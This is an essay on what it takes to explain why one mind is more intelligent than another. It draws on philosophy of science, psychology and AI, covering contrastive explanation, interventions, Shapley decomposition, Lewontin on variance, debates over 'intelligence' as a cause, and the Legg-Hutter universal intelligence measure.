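# Why one mind is more intelligent than another: describing the difference and explaining it

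## The question and what would answer it

Intelligence, as most psychologists and AI researchers use the word, is a general ability to perform many different tasks. Minds differ in this ability. Some people solve harder problems than others, humans can do a great deal that chimpanzees cannot, and new language models (programs that learn from very large amounts of text and can then answer questions and carry out tasks) regularly outperform the ones they replace. Psychologists, biologists and computer scientists have proposed many causes for these differences, such as bigger memories, bigger brains, language, culture and more training data. To judge these proposals, we need some idea of what an explanation of a difference must contain. Philosophers of science have studied that problem for decades, mostly using examples about famines, diseases and barometers, and their answers apply fairly well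 to minds.

### Describing, predicting and explaining

Suppose one chess program, A, regularly beats another, B. "A beats B" reports the results of their games, while "A beats B because it stores more positions" adds a cause. Storage is a plausible cause because a chess program, as it searches possible continuations, keeps reaching the same positions through different orders of moves. A table of the positions it has already examined, called a hash table, saves it from repeating the work. But the report could be true and the cause wrong, since A might have the larger table and win because it runs on a faster chip.

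A descriptive comparison, such as "A beats B", is a statement that one system scores higher, solves more or learns faster than another, without giving a reason. The capability gap is the difference between what the two systems can do under the same conditions, and an explanation has to account for it.

A description can predict well without explaining anything. Elo ratings measure chess players' strength from their past results, and a player rated 200 points above an opponent should take about 76 per cent of the points when they meet. The ratings don't explain why that player is stronger. *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention* (Woodward, 1997) makes the same point with a barometer. A falling barometer predicts a storm because a drop in atmospheric pressure causes both, but moving the barometer's needle would not start or stop a storm. Likewise, raising a player's number in the rating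 list would not make the player win more games.

Researchers who study intelligence mainly compare people, species or machines. Psychologists give people a battery of tests (vocabulary, puzzles, memory for digits) and compare each person's total with those of others the same age. People who score well on one test tend to score well on the others, and psychologists summarise this pattern with a statistical general factor. Experimenters compare species by giving animals and humans, often young children, tasks that are as similar as possible, then counting how many each species solves or how many trials it needs. Developers compare machines by running every system on the same fixed set of problems, called a benchmark, or by having the systems play against one another.

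An explanation of why one mind is more intelligent than another can start from just a gap in their performance on some task under stated conditions. Psychology and AI researchers usually also assume that a single scale fits every mind, but the explanation doesn't need that assumption. *Extended Intelligence* (Barack and Jaegle, 2022) rejects it.

### Why this rather than that

"Why does A beat B?" calls for a contrastive explanation, which answers "why this rather than that?" by citing a difference between the two cases. Lipton's *Making a Difference* begins with a famine in India. A peasant attributes it to the drought, and a World Health Organization official to the government's failure to store enough food. Both can be right, because the peasant wants to know why the famine came this year rather than in other years, while the official wants to know why it came to India rather than to other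 countries. Lipton calls the alternative that did not happen the foil. According to Miller (2018), people tend to ask such questions when an event surprises them, and the foil is then what they had expected.

Changing the comparison in a why-question can completely change the answer. As the philosopher Khalifa points out, explaining why Jane rather than John did well in chemistry is very different from explaining why Jane did well in chemistry rather than in biology. Similarly, language may help to explain why a human solves a problem and a chimpanzee fails, but it cannot explain why one fluent adult solves it and another fails, even if both needed language to understand the instructions.

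Philosophers disagree about which causes explain why one thing happened rather than another. David Lewis proposed citing a cause of the actual outcome that would not have been a cause of the alternative, had it occurred. Lipton objects with a case in which Smith contracts paresis, a brain disease that follows untreated syphilis in some patients, and Jones does not. If both men had syphilis, Smith's syphilis passes Lewis's test, because it caused his paresis and would not have caused Jones's. But it does not explain why Smith rather than Jones got paresis, because Jones had syphilis too.

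Under Lipton's own proposal, the difference model, an explanation must cite a cause in Smith's case that has no counterpart of the same type in Jones's. Syphilis explains the contrast if only Smith had it, but if both men had it, something else must explain it. Researchers reason the same way in a controlled experiment when they look for a cause among the differences between two otherwise similar cases. On this model, a big hash table explains A's wins only if B doesn't have one as big.

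A complete account of how one mind works may therefore not explain why it surpasses another. Lipton imagines that a car belches thick black smoke and God gives its owner a full explanation of the smoke, including every law and condition. The explanation may not help much, because many causes of the smoke are also causes of the car's normal running, and removing one of them might only stop the engine. The owner needs to know why the car smokes *rather than running normally*.

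A perfect line-by-line account of program A would also explain every move it makes. But if B shares nine-tenths of A's code, then nine-tenths of the account is irrelevant to why A wins, and we can identify the relevant tenth only by looking at B. Similarly, a finished theory of the human brain would be a great achievement, but it would not show which parts of the machinery chimpanzees lack.

### Differences that matter

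Many differences between two systems don't affect what they can do. A and B, for example, have different names and authors. Barack and Jaegle note that people may have dramatically different brains without differing in intelligence as a result. A difference-maker is a factor that differs between two systems and whose change would change the gap in what they can do, so identifying one requires knowing what would happen if the factor changed.

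For Woodward, an explanation answers what he calls "what if things had been different" questions. One of his examples is the electric field around a long charged wire. The textbook derivation shows how the field would change if the wire carried more charge or if someone bent it into a circle. It also shows that the field would stay the same if iron replaced copper. So the wire's charge and shape help explain the field, but its metal does not.

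The questions are about interventions, which change one factor while holding the others fixed to see what it causes. Woodward's definition is stricter than this everyday idea. An intervention on X, made to find out whether X causes Y, must be the entire reason X changed, must affect Y only through X, and must not coincide with another cause of Y. If a technician enlarges B's table by moving the program to a new computer that also has a faster processor, B's improvement is no evidence about storage.

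Woodward concedes that the definition cannot reduce causation to anything simpler, because it uses the word "cause". He denies that this makes the test circular in practice. That seems right, because a person can find out whether the new computer has a faster processor without already knowing whether storage helps a computer win games.

Such interventions are easy to make in software. The developers of Stockfish, a free chess program, varied the size of one version's hash table from 1 to 256 megabytes. Stockfish's *Useful data* reports how many Elo points the program lost with a smaller table.

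Nobody can do this to a chimpanzee. Woodward does not require that anyone be able to, since a natural process can count as an intervention, and a claim about what would happen if something changed can be true even if the change is physically impossible. But the evidence is weaker when nobody can make the change. In Lipton's question, Jones stands in for Smith as he would have been without paresis, which nobody can observe. Jones is a good stand-in if the two men are alike in nearly everything else. A chimpanzee is a poor stand-in for a human without language, because chimpanzees also differ from humans in brain size, upbringing, diet and much else.

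### Levels of explanation

Two people can name different causes of the same gap in intelligence and both be right if they are describing the system at different levels. The usual scheme of levels comes from the vision scientist David Marr, who complained in *The Philosophy and the Approach* (1982) that research on single nerve cells described their behaviour without explaining it. Physiologists had found cells that respond to the sight of a hand, but the discovery did not enable anyone to program a hand-detector.

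He proposed that one must understand any information-processing device at three levels, and illustrated them with a cash register:

- **Computation:** what the device does, and why that is the right thing to do. The register adds. It should add because a fair bill obeys certain rules (buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods makes no difference, a returned item cancels its price), and those rules together define addition.
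- **Representation and algorithm:** how it does it. Most registers use Arabic numerals, start from the right and carry.
- **Hardware:** the physical parts that carry out the procedure, whether cogs or transistors. A child with a pencil may follow the same algorithm as the register.

One cash register may finish before another because it has faster circuits or because it uses a better notation. Multiplication is much harder in Roman numerals than in Arabic ones, whatever the machine is made of. If one register keeps giving wrong totals, it may be computing something other than a sum.

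A proposed explanation should state its level, because explanations at different levels can both be right. In the chess case, "A has more memory chips" is an answer about hardware, and "A looks positions up where B has to search them again" is an answer about the algorithm. The two are compatible because the chips make the larger table possible and the table saves the search. Similarly, people arguing over whether "more neurons" or "a better way of learning" explains some gap may not disagree, if the extra neurons are what make the better way of learning possible. They do disagree if one side holds that the neurons would have helped without the new method, or that the method would have worked without the neurons.

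Philosophers disagree about how far down an explanation should go. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* describes a long argument between philosophers such as Carl Craver, who regards an account that omits relevant detail as only a sketch of a mechanism, and others who think that omitting detail can improve an explanation. Explaining a difference between two systems avoids much of this dispute, because the explanation can omit any detail they share, at whatever level.

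### When causes interact

Two systems seldom differ in only one respect, and Lipton did not say what an explanation requires when several differences act at once.

A small invented example shows the difficulty. Let a program's score be its memory multiplied by its speed.

| Program | Memory | Speed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| B with A's memory | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| B with A's speed | 2 | 3 | 6 |
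| A | 4 | 3 | 12 |

A scores 8 points higher than B. Giving B only A's memory adds 4 points, and giving it only A's speed adds 2. The remaining 2 points appear only when B gets both, so neither factor alone accounts for them.

Starting from A instead gives a different discrepancy. A loses 6 points when given B's memory and 4 when given B's speed, and these losses add up to 10, which is more than the whole gap. Researchers who add components and researchers who remove them (called ablation in machine learning) can therefore report different sizes for the same cause, even if neither group has made a mistake.

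One way to make the contributions add up is to change the factors one after the other. If memory changes first, it adds 4 points and speed then adds another 4. If speed changes first, it adds 2 and memory then adds 6. Either order accounts for all 8 points, but each factor's share depends on the order. Economists who study income inequality have the same problem. *Decomposition scheme matters more than you may think* (2021) shows that a standard formula in that field assigns the whole joint effect to one factor or the other, depending on which one the economist assumes changed first.

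Averaging over the two orders removes the dependence on order. Memory gets (4 + 6) / 2 = 5 points and speed gets (4 + 2) / 2 = 3. This average is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. *Climate-model factor separation with Shapley values and efficient sampling* (Jansma, 2026) shows that, for any number of factors, averaging over all orders gives the same result as dividing each joint effect equally among the factors that produce it. Here, memory and speed each get one of the 2 leftover points.

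Joint effects can be large. Jansma ran a simplified climate model with 14 factors and measured how far, and for how many years, warming exceeded 2°C. All 14 together gave 141.30 degree-years. Their separate effects added up to only 108.85, so 23 per cent of the result came from their interaction.

The split into 5 and 3 is still a convention. Shapley's rule is the only one that meets a certain set of conditions, such as giving equal shares to factors with the same effects, but nothing about the two programs makes those conditions necessary. One could instead divide the leftover 2 points in proportion to what each factor adds alone, which gives memory 5⅓ and speed 2⅔. Or one could compare scores by ratio. A's memory doubles B's score and A's speed multiplies it by one and a half, in either order, so nothing is left over to divide. Whether the two causes "interact" at all thus depends on the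 scale of the score, and few intelligence tests have a scale fixed by anything outside the test. The four scores in the table don't depend on convention, and an experimenter could check them.

Shares calculated from observed data rather than experiments can also be misleading. *Measuring Variable Importance Using Proportional Inclusive Marginal Effects* (2026) includes a case in which a variable that doesn't affect the outcome gets a positive Shapley share only because it correlates with one that does. If expensive chess programs usually ran on good hardware, the same calculation could attribute some of their wins to their price.

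### Variance and causes

The geneticist Richard Lewontin made the best-known version of this argument about genes and environments in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (1974, reprinted 2006). If two men build a wall by laying bricks, we can measure their contributions by counting the bricks each laid. But suppose that one man only makes the mortar and his partner does all the bricklaying. Measuring their shares by the amounts of mortar and brick in the wall would then be absurd. It is just as absurd to say how many inches of a man's height come from his genes.

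Scientists have usually got round this by asking what share of the *variance* in height in a population, the spread of individuals around the average, goes with genetic differences and what share with environmental ones. Lewontin objects that this replaces the original question almost without anyone noticing. The answer depends on which genotypes and environments are common in the population, so it describes only that population and does not, in general, show how the causes work.

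In a population with equal numbers of the four invented programs in the table, memory accounts for about 71 per cent of the variance in scores, speed for about 26 per cent and their interaction for about 3 per cent. The same interaction made up a quarter of the gap between A and B. In a population where every program has a memory of 4 and only speed varies, speed accounts for all of the variance and memory for none, even though memory still multiplies the score exactly as it did before.

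By the same reasoning, a trait can have a heritability of 1, meaning that genetic differences account for all of its variance in some population, and a simple change of environment could still alter the trait completely. Lewontin argues that explaining a trait requires its norm of reaction, a record of what each genotype produces in each environment. The little table of scores is a norm of reaction for programs. Those for organisms are scarce, and he thought them impossible to obtain for complex human traits, since nobody can raise the same human genotype in a range of environments. He gives one for the survival of fruit-fly larvae at three temperatures. Many of its curves cross, so which strain survives better depends on the temperature.

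He allows an exception where the effects of genes and environment simply add, since variance then corresponds to causes, but one has to show that they add, not assume it. Northcott has since extended the criticism to the general use of variance as a measure of causal strength in biology. Taylor (2006), in *"The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" Revisited*, criticizes Lewontin's own examples because they blur the statistical effect of a genotype or a location with the measurable factors behind it, and so hide how hard it is to get from the effect to the factors. The objection also applies to the programs above, because their memory and speed were given as numbers, whereas a psychologist starts with the scores and has to discover what the factors are.

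### Four tests for a proposed cause

1. Does the proposed cause differ between the two systems?
2. Can one identify it independently of the scores it is supposed to explain?
3. Does changing it change the gap?
4. Does it predict where the gap will be large and where it will be small?

Hash table size passes the first two tests as an explanation when A's table is larger than B's, because anyone can check both sizes before a game begins. "A has a deeper grasp of chess" would fail the second if the only evidence of the deeper grasp were the wins. The Stockfish experiment provides the evidence for the third. In comparisons between people, the nearest equivalent is usually a training trial. Between species, there may be only indirect evidence, such as related species that differ in the proposed cause and little else.

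The fourth test is whether an explanation that holds over one range also holds over others. Storage should matter because a program whose table is full has to discard positions it may need again, so extra memory should help a lot when the table is crowded and hardly at all when there is room to spare. Across the Stockfish runs, the tables were on average between 10 and 95 per cent full. In *Hash experiment*, a chess-engine tester who posts as fastgm tried tables from 128 to 2,048 megabytes with a different program, Komodo Dragon, in games of two minutes a side plus a second a move. He had expected a bigger difference, and concluded that table size was more or less irrelevant at this pace. This fits the prediction, but it is weak evidence because it covers only one program at one pace. "It stores more positions" may therefore be a good explanation of why a program with 64 megabytes beats an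 identical one with 1 megabyte, but a poor one when the two have 2,048 and 128 megabytes.

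## Whether "because it is more intelligent" explains anything

In the last scene of Molière's comedy *The Imaginary Invalid* (1673), examiners ask a would-be doctor why opium puts people to sleep. He replies that it has a "dormitive virtue", a power to cause sleep, and they applaud him. Philosophers have used the joke ever since against explanations that only rename what they should explain. A pharmacologist today would answer that opium contains morphine, which chemists can find in a poppy without putting anyone to sleep. Morphine binds to receptors on nerve cells and makes the cells less active.

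People often explain minds the way the doctor explained opium. An observer sees a woman solve hard problems, concludes that she is intelligent, and then says that she solves them because she is intelligent. This explanation fails the second of the four tests for a proposed cause, because nothing identifies the cause except the performance it is supposed to explain.

Saying that a pupil solved today's puzzle because she is intelligent is not circular if there is separate evidence of her intelligence, such as last year's tests. But it still doesn't explain why she does well on both the tests and the puzzle.

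The doctor's answer has a similarly limited use. It would have been reasonable if the examiners had asked why a patient who had taken opium fell asleep during a sermon, since it identifies the drug rather than the sermon as the cause. But they asked why opium causes sleep at all, and his answer doesn't explain that. Much of the argument about "intelligence" as an explanation comes from confusing why a mind succeeded on some occasion with why it is better at such things in general.

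### Ryle's railway and Barrow's runner

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle thought that the noun "intelligence" misleads us. In a passage quoted in Ed Brandon's course notes for the University of the West Indies, he says that we can sensibly ask how much water is in a reservoir, but not how much intelligence is in a person. He compares the second question with asking how much efficiency there is in British Railways. An inspector can compare this year's punctuality, accident rate or timetables with last year's, or with those of the Belgian railways, but these comparisons don't add up to a total amount of efficiency. Nor can anyone say what fraction of the efficiency comes from nationalisation and what fraction from electricity, whereas we can often measure how much water each tributary brings to a reservoir. Lewontin objected similarly to dividing a man's height between his genes and his environment.

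Brandon grants that the adverb "intelligently" is more basic than the noun, but he denies that this rules out a general account. A quick marathon lasts much longer than a slow 1,000 metres, but in both cases "quick" means "in less time than is normal for that kind of race". Combining a runner's quickness over several distances would require first comparing each time with the usual time for that distance. Psychologists do something similar when they compare a person's test results with those of others the same age.

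Ryle also held that someone who acts intelligently in one field need not do so in another. This is partly a question of fact. If the railways that ran on time also had fewer accidents and clearer timetables, an inspector would have good reason to look for a shared cause, such as better management, but "efficiency" would still not be the name of that cause.

Economics from the Top Down's *Why 'General Intelligence' Doesn't Exist* (2020) replaces the word "intelligence" with "performance". According to the essay, school tests measure performance on particular tasks, while IQ tests (batteries of mental tests scaled so that the average score is 100) supposedly measure something more general. In its example, a friend has just taken a "general performance test", and most people would want to know what the friend had to perform.

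Robin Barrow argues in *Developing Intelligence* (1992), a paper on the philosophy of education, that to be intelligent just is to have the capacity to reason and behave with understanding about complex and serious matters. He thinks this capacity is not a sign of something else behind it, just as we need not suppose that fast runners have some material thing in them called "fastness". On this definition, saying that a woman understands such matters because she is intelligent would explain nothing. Barrow accepts that her understanding must have causes and may require a certain state of the brain, but denies that "intelligence" means that state.

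Fast runners differ from slow ones in their muscles, hearts and lungs. Barrow's argument is compatible with looking for equivalent differences between minds. It implies only that having the word "intelligence" does not mean scientists have found them.

### Howe and Sternberg

In *Intelligence as an explanation* (1988), the psychologist Michael Howe argued against using "intelligence" as a causal explanation. In *Can IQ change?* (1998), he distinguished two meanings of the word. It may be simply an abstract noun for the state of being intelligent, or it may name an inherent and largely immutable quality that *causes* people to be intelligent to varying degrees. He thought that proof that IQ cannot change would make the second meaning more believable, so he set out to show that IQ can change.

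Some of the changes Howe cites are large. Adopted children can average around 20 IQ points more than their biological parents and siblings. Critics replied that the gains from preschool programmes often fade, and Howe answered that most new abilities fade when people have no chance to use them. One programme greatly improved the mathematics of inner-city boys, but they fell back because nobody was teaching them what they needed to keep up their scores. He also points out that most of the early programmes in Head Start, the American preschool scheme, lasted no more than two months, or around 180 hours, while a committed young musician needs about 3,000 hours of lessons and practice to reach the top grade of the British music examinations. He answers the objection that IQ scores are stable from year to year by comparing them to telephone numbers, which are also stable but can be changed.

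This evidence counts against the claim that intelligence is immutable much more than against the claim that it is a cause. A runner's fitness changes with training and still helps the runner win races. On Woodward's account of causation, a factor that people can change is easier to establish as a cause, because they can change it and see what happens. Permanence wouldn't have shown that intelligence was a cause either, since a person's blood group stays the same for life and has nothing to do with solving puzzles. Howe's remaining criticism is that anyone who treats intelligence as a cause must say what it is, apart from the ability to do well.

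Robert Sternberg, then a psychologist at Yale, replied to Howe in the same journal. His own theory shows one way to meet the demand. *Toward a triarchic theory of human intelligence* (Sternberg, 1984) defines intelligent behaviour by how people adapt to, shape and choose the environments that matter in their lives. A separate part of the theory deals with the mental components that produce this behaviour.

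The UWI notes reprint an example of how such components might work. Vocabulary is one of the best single indicators of a person's overall score, and Sternberg suggests this is because people learn most words by working them out from context, which requires them to pick out the relevant information, combine it, and compare it with what they already know. He used 17 short passages to illustrate and train these steps. In one, a man on a blind date fails to suppress an "eructation", and his companion's disdain turns to disgust. A reader who puts those clues together can guess that an eructation is a belch.

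So "she knows more words because she is more intelligent" becomes "she knows more words because she is better at finding and combining clues". The second statement could be false, and an experimenter could test it by training people to find clues and seeing whether they then learned more words than untrained people. But Brandon points out that to follow the instruction to separate relevant from irrelevant information, a person must already know which is which. If "selective encoding", Sternberg's name for this step, means only that a person somehow picks the right information, the theory still relies on a dormitive virtue, though a narrower one. The theory makes progress to the extent that it explains how the person picks the right information.

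### Intelligence and betterness

The economist Robin Hanson raised a similar doubt about machines in *The Betterness Explosion* (June 2011), where he criticised the idea of an intelligence explosion. In such an explosion, an AI system that can improve its own design becomes more intelligent, uses its new intelligence to improve itself further, and soon far surpasses everyone else. Hanson wrote that a comprehensive theory of intelligence is pretty much a comprehensive theory of betterness, and that such theories can exist but are unlikely to add great power.

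A commenter on Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, called the comparison ridiculous. A better cup of tea, a better car and a better planet have no mechanism in common, so no single change could improve them all. But intelligent behaviour might well have a common mechanism, and improving it would then improve performance in general.

The critic is right that the two words differ in this respect. All mental tasks involve taking in information and using it to choose what to do, while cups of tea and planets share nothing comparable. But the reply shows only that a common mechanism is possible. Until somebody identifies one, "more intelligent" means little more than "better at many mental tasks". Hanson later defined the word in almost exactly those terms. In a passage from his book *The Age of Em* that appears in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016), making an AI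 "smarter" means making it better able to do a wide range of mental tasks *given fixed resources*. The condition of fixed resources excludes a system that does more only because it has more hardware, but it doesn't identify what the better system has instead.

Without such a restriction, the word covers almost any kind of advantage. In Hanania's interview with him, *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*, Hanson said that any ordinary corporation is a superintelligence of sorts, because it can do much more than any individual human. That may be a fair description, but a corporation can do more mostly because it employs a lot of people.

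Another commenter on the blog thought that engineers could manage without a theory of intelligence. They could add neurons to a copy of a brain running on a computer and see whether it ran mazes better. This would be an intervention in Woodward's sense, and the result would be useful whether or not anyone called the improved brain "more intelligent".

### Deleting the word

*The Futility of Intelligence*, an essay by XiXiDu, a user of the internet forum LessWrong, offers two tests of whether the word "intelligence" adds anything. The first is to delete it. One example is the prediction that an AI will use its superhuman intelligence to invent nanotechnology and so take over the world. With the intelligence deleted, the prediction is still that the AI will take over the world by inventing nanotechnology, and XiXiDu thinks nothing is lost. The second test is to replace "intelligence" with "magic".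 If "superhuman magic is able to use the internet to gain physical manipulators" is as informative as the original sentence, then the original explained nothing.

XiXiDu accepts explanations that name a procedure. If someone asks how a computer sorted a list, "it used quicksort" is a good answer because quicksort is a definite series of steps that anyone can look up. "A thinking machine did it" doesn't identify any steps, and would fit any list and any machine.

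One commenter noticed that the deletion test works only because the sentence about nanotechnology already includes how the AI will succeed. Suppose the sentence were instead that the AI would use its intelligence to do something unforeseeable. If we delete the mention of intelligence, the AI does something unforeseeable, but very few unforeseeable actions would give it control of the world. Something has to explain how the AI finds one of those few, and "intelligence" is a name for whatever that is.

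The best-known reply came from the blogger Scott Alexander, then writing as Yvain. If someone says that a cheetah won a race because it was fast, we learn that it didn't win because of a head start or because the other animals weren't trying. Likewise, "General Lee won his battles because he was intelligent" rules out overwhelming numbers, better technology and luck as the reason. Both statements leave the listener with fewer possible explanations than before. The word "magic" would be just as informative if it meant the same thing as "intelligence".

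Yvain adds that an explanation need not go down to the lowest level. We could explain the cheetah's speed by its muscles and metabolism, and the general's intelligence by the connections in his brain, but no one complains when a historian of the First World War leaves out the electrons in the assassin's head. He considers an explanation empty when it cites something on the same level as what it explains.

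This rule is useful, but how it applies depends on the question. "He is intelligent" can explain why Lee won a battle, because a general's ability and a single victory are on different levels. The ability is a lasting disposition (a tendency to behave in a certain way in certain conditions, as glass tends to break when dropped), and the victory is one of its results. If we ask why Lee was a better general than his opponents, the disposition itself needs explaining, and "because he was more intelligent" is on the same level as the question. Asking why one mind is more intelligent than another is always a question of this second kind.

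### Luck and skill

Even explaining a single victory requires evidence, and another commenter doubted that a record of wins could provide it. An analyst can count soldiers and roughly estimate the effect of faster-firing guns or better supply lines. Tactical ability is much harder to measure without making generals fight repeatedly, and even then luck would produce a few impressive records. Among generals of equal ability, one in sixteen will win four even battles in a row by luck, and he will probably be able to give a convincing explanation for his wins.

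Yvain answered that, if skill and luck were equally likely beforehand, four wins should make us about 93 per cent confident that the general was skilled. If a skilled general never loses, the exact figure is 16/17, or 94 per cent. But the result depends heavily on how common skill is. If only one general in twenty is that good, the same four wins leave the chance of skill at 46 per cent. If a skilled general also wins only three out of four evenly matched battles, that chance falls to 21 per cent.

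The commenter compared the generals with investment funds. A company can start many funds, quietly close the ones that do badly, and advertise the past results of the others as evidence of skill. A customer who sees only the remaining funds doesn't know how many the company started.

Evidence other than the general's victories can help support the explanation for them. Yvain suggested looking at his grades at military college, his skill at chess and wargames, and other generals' opinions of his tactics. Another participant suggested writing down predictions before the event.

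The grades and the chess raise another problem, because the general may be skilled only at tactics. Yvain's critic suspected that generals and chess players have relatively little knowledge in common, and that people speak of general ability when they should be listing what somebody knows how to do. Yvain replied by comparing humans with dogs. A dog would make a terrible general, even if someone read it Clausewitz's *On War*, and would also be terrible at chess, mathematics and cooking. Humans did not evolve a separate ability for submarine warfare, so he argued that something more general must explain why they are better at it than dogs. This is a good argument that the human advantage is broad, but it doesn't show what the advantage consists of, or that a similarly broad advantage separates one competent general from another.

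### Bundles of correlations

In *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023), Alexander argues that "intelligence" is no more mysterious than "strength", and that both words stand for bundles of useful correlations. Saying that the boxer Mike Tyson is stronger than Alexander's grandmother means that he would beat her at lifting weights, boxing, wrestling and so on. These claims are nearly always true or false together, so one word can summarize them. Between Tyson and Arnold Schwarzenegger, some may be true and others false, and then the question of who is stronger may have no answer. If arm strength turned out to be unrelated to grip strength or to winning fights, people should stop using the word "strength".

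He thinks that intelligence passes this test about as well as strength does. People's scores on the verbal and mathematical parts of the SAT, an American university admissions test, have a correlation of 0.72 (a correlation of 1 would mean that the two always rise and fall together). Grip strength in one hand has a correlation of 0.76 with grip strength in the other. Einstein is therefore more intelligent than a toddler in an ordinary sense, although it may be pointless to ask whether he was more intelligent than Beethoven.

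So far, this description justifies calling one mind more intelligent than another, and it allows predictions, just as someone who has seen Tyson wrestle can guess that he lifts more than the grandmother. But the fact that Einstein beats a toddler at arithmetic, riddles and reading does not explain why he beats the toddler at arithmetic. A correlation between two abilities doesn't show what produces it either, and whether a single general factor does so is a separate dispute.

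Alexander then offers causes. Muscles in the same body share hormones, health and training, and mental abilities share an upbringing, a diet and a brain. More generally, he describes a brain or an artificial neural network as a "blob" that learns, and says it will do better at a wide range of tasks if it is bigger, has its parts arranged more cleverly and gets more training data. He says this explains why chimps are smarter than cows, why Einstein was smarter than the reader, and why GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, was smarter than the earlier GPT-2.

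The essay's claim about size and training data, if it is true, does explain the difference, because someone can measure both without giving the system a test. Arrangement is more doubtful. An engineer can describe how one network's layers differ from another's, and that description might be part of a real explanation. But if the only evidence that an arrangement is "cleverer" is that the system with it does better, then "cleverer arrangement" only restates that result, just as "dormitive virtue" only restates that opium causes sleep.

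The three causes may not matter equally in every comparison. Alexander puts the correlation between brain size and intelligence among people at about 0.2, so brain size is associated with only about 4 per cent of the variance in their scores. A bigger brain probably wasn't the main reason Einstein was smarter than a typical person, even if size matters a great deal between chimps and cows.

### Predicting without explaining

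Curry (2021) argues in *Street Smarts* that when people call somebody smart, they mean that the person is good, compared with others, at solving problems the speaker thinks worth solving. They are usually not offering a theory of the brain, but they can use the description to predict that the person will succeed at a task nobody has yet seen them try, and to explain a success as earned.

The prediction is more accurate when the new task is closely related to the old ones. Curry describes a study in Usenge, Kenya, where Sternberg and Elena Grigorenko tested children's knowledge of herbal medicines, which the children used to treat themselves and others for parasitic illnesses. This knowledge did not correlate with scores on a standard test of abstract reasoning, and it correlated negatively with scores on a test of English vocabulary. Many families there did not particularly value formal schooling.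 A visitor who chose the child with the best English to find a remedy would, on average, have chosen one who knew less about herbal medicines than the other children did.

The statement "it is more intelligent" is less useful for predicting what a machine will do than for predicting what a person will do. An employer who learns that an accountant has mastered tax law can assume that she can also do many easier things, but the same assumption is less safe for a machine. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* describes AI systems that combine superhuman insight with errors that few humans would make, and concludes that no single linear quantity can capture such a profile without being arbitrary.

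A good prediction can still leave the cause unknown. Flynn (1994), criticising psychologists who study behaviour without reference to mental states, observes that a coach can measure a high-jumper's performance and physique without knowing what is on the athlete's mind. But to explain a bad jump or improve the next one, the coach would benefit from knowing whether the athlete was worried about a partner leaving. Similarly, with the two chess programs, a spectator who suspects that B lost because its computer crashed learns something from hearing that A is the stronger program. But a programmer who wants to make B as strong as A still has to find out whether A has a larger table, a faster chip or a better way of choosing which moves to examine.

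## Whether minds can be ranked and whether a measured gap is real

Game records show whether one chess program beats another, but it is harder to establish that one mind is more intelligent than another. Each may be better at some tasks, so that neither is more intelligent overall. If one does score higher, the reason may be that it has sharper eyesight or wants the reward more. In either case, there would be no overall advantage in intelligence for a theory to explain.

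### One score for every agent

The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to put all minds on one scale. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent is anything that receives information and acts on it. An environment is whatever the agent interacts with, such as a maze, a game or an exam, and it includes the rule for giving rewards. In one of their examples, the agent guesses in each round how many of two coins will land heads, and it receives a dollar if it is right.

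They turn the definition into a formula:

> Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

- **π** is the agent, which is formally a rule that gives the probability of each action after any history of observations, rewards and earlier actions.
- **μ** is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each next observation and reward.
- **E** is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
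- **V(π, μ)** is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- **K(μ)** is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on some chosen computer. That computer is the reference machine.
- **2^(−K(μ))** is the environment's weight. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- **Υ** (the Greek letter upsilon) is the total, which they call the agent's universal intelligence.

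The weights cannot all be equal, because there are infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple ones because they think an intelligent agent should prefer simple hypotheses. For example, almost everyone asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 answers 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers, for k = 1 to 4, and gives 58 next, but someone who answers 58 on an IQ test gets the question wrong.

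Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, has very low intelligence on this measure because chess is only one environment and a fairly complex one. A crude program that records which action has brought the most reward after each observation ranks above Deep Blue because it can learn a little in almost any environment. Nobody can calculate the exact scores, since no program can compute K for every environment. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) therefore describes the measure as a theoretical definition unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly.

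### How the weights decide the order

Suppose programs A and B face only two environments, a maze and a card game. A collects all the available reward in the maze and none in the card game, while B collects 40% in the maze and all of it in the card game. If the maze takes one bit to describe and the card game two, their weights are 1/2 and 1/4. If the card game takes one bit and the maze two, the weights swap.

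| Program | Maze | Card game | Total if the maze is simpler | Total if the card game is simpler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.4 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.6 |

Program A leads 0.5 to 0.45 with one set of weights, and program B leads 0.6 to 0.25 with the other, although neither program's abilities have changed.

Which environment is simpler depends on the reference machine, because a program that is short in one machine's language may be long in another's. Switching machines can lengthen any description by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that makes the new machine imitate the old one. Changes within this limit can still alter the ranking, because ten extra bits divide an environment's weight by about a thousand. In the table, changing each description by one bit is enough to reverse the order. Legg and Hutter admit that the order of two agents can change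 with the machine, though they expect the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the machines are simple.

Without a restriction on the reference machine, the effect can be as large as one likes. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove this using AIXI, a theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score on the reference machine it is designed for. Given an AIXI designed for one machine, they define an environment that never rewards an agent that starts with the same action as that AIXI, and always gives the maximum reward to an agent that starts with any other. A computer could simulate this environment, so it belongs in the sum, and a second reference machine can give it 99.9 per cent of the weight. On the second machine, that AIXI scores at most 0.001, and every agent that starts differently scores at least 0.999. They also prove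 that any agent a computer could run, even one that does nothing, comes as close as one likes to the top score on some machine.

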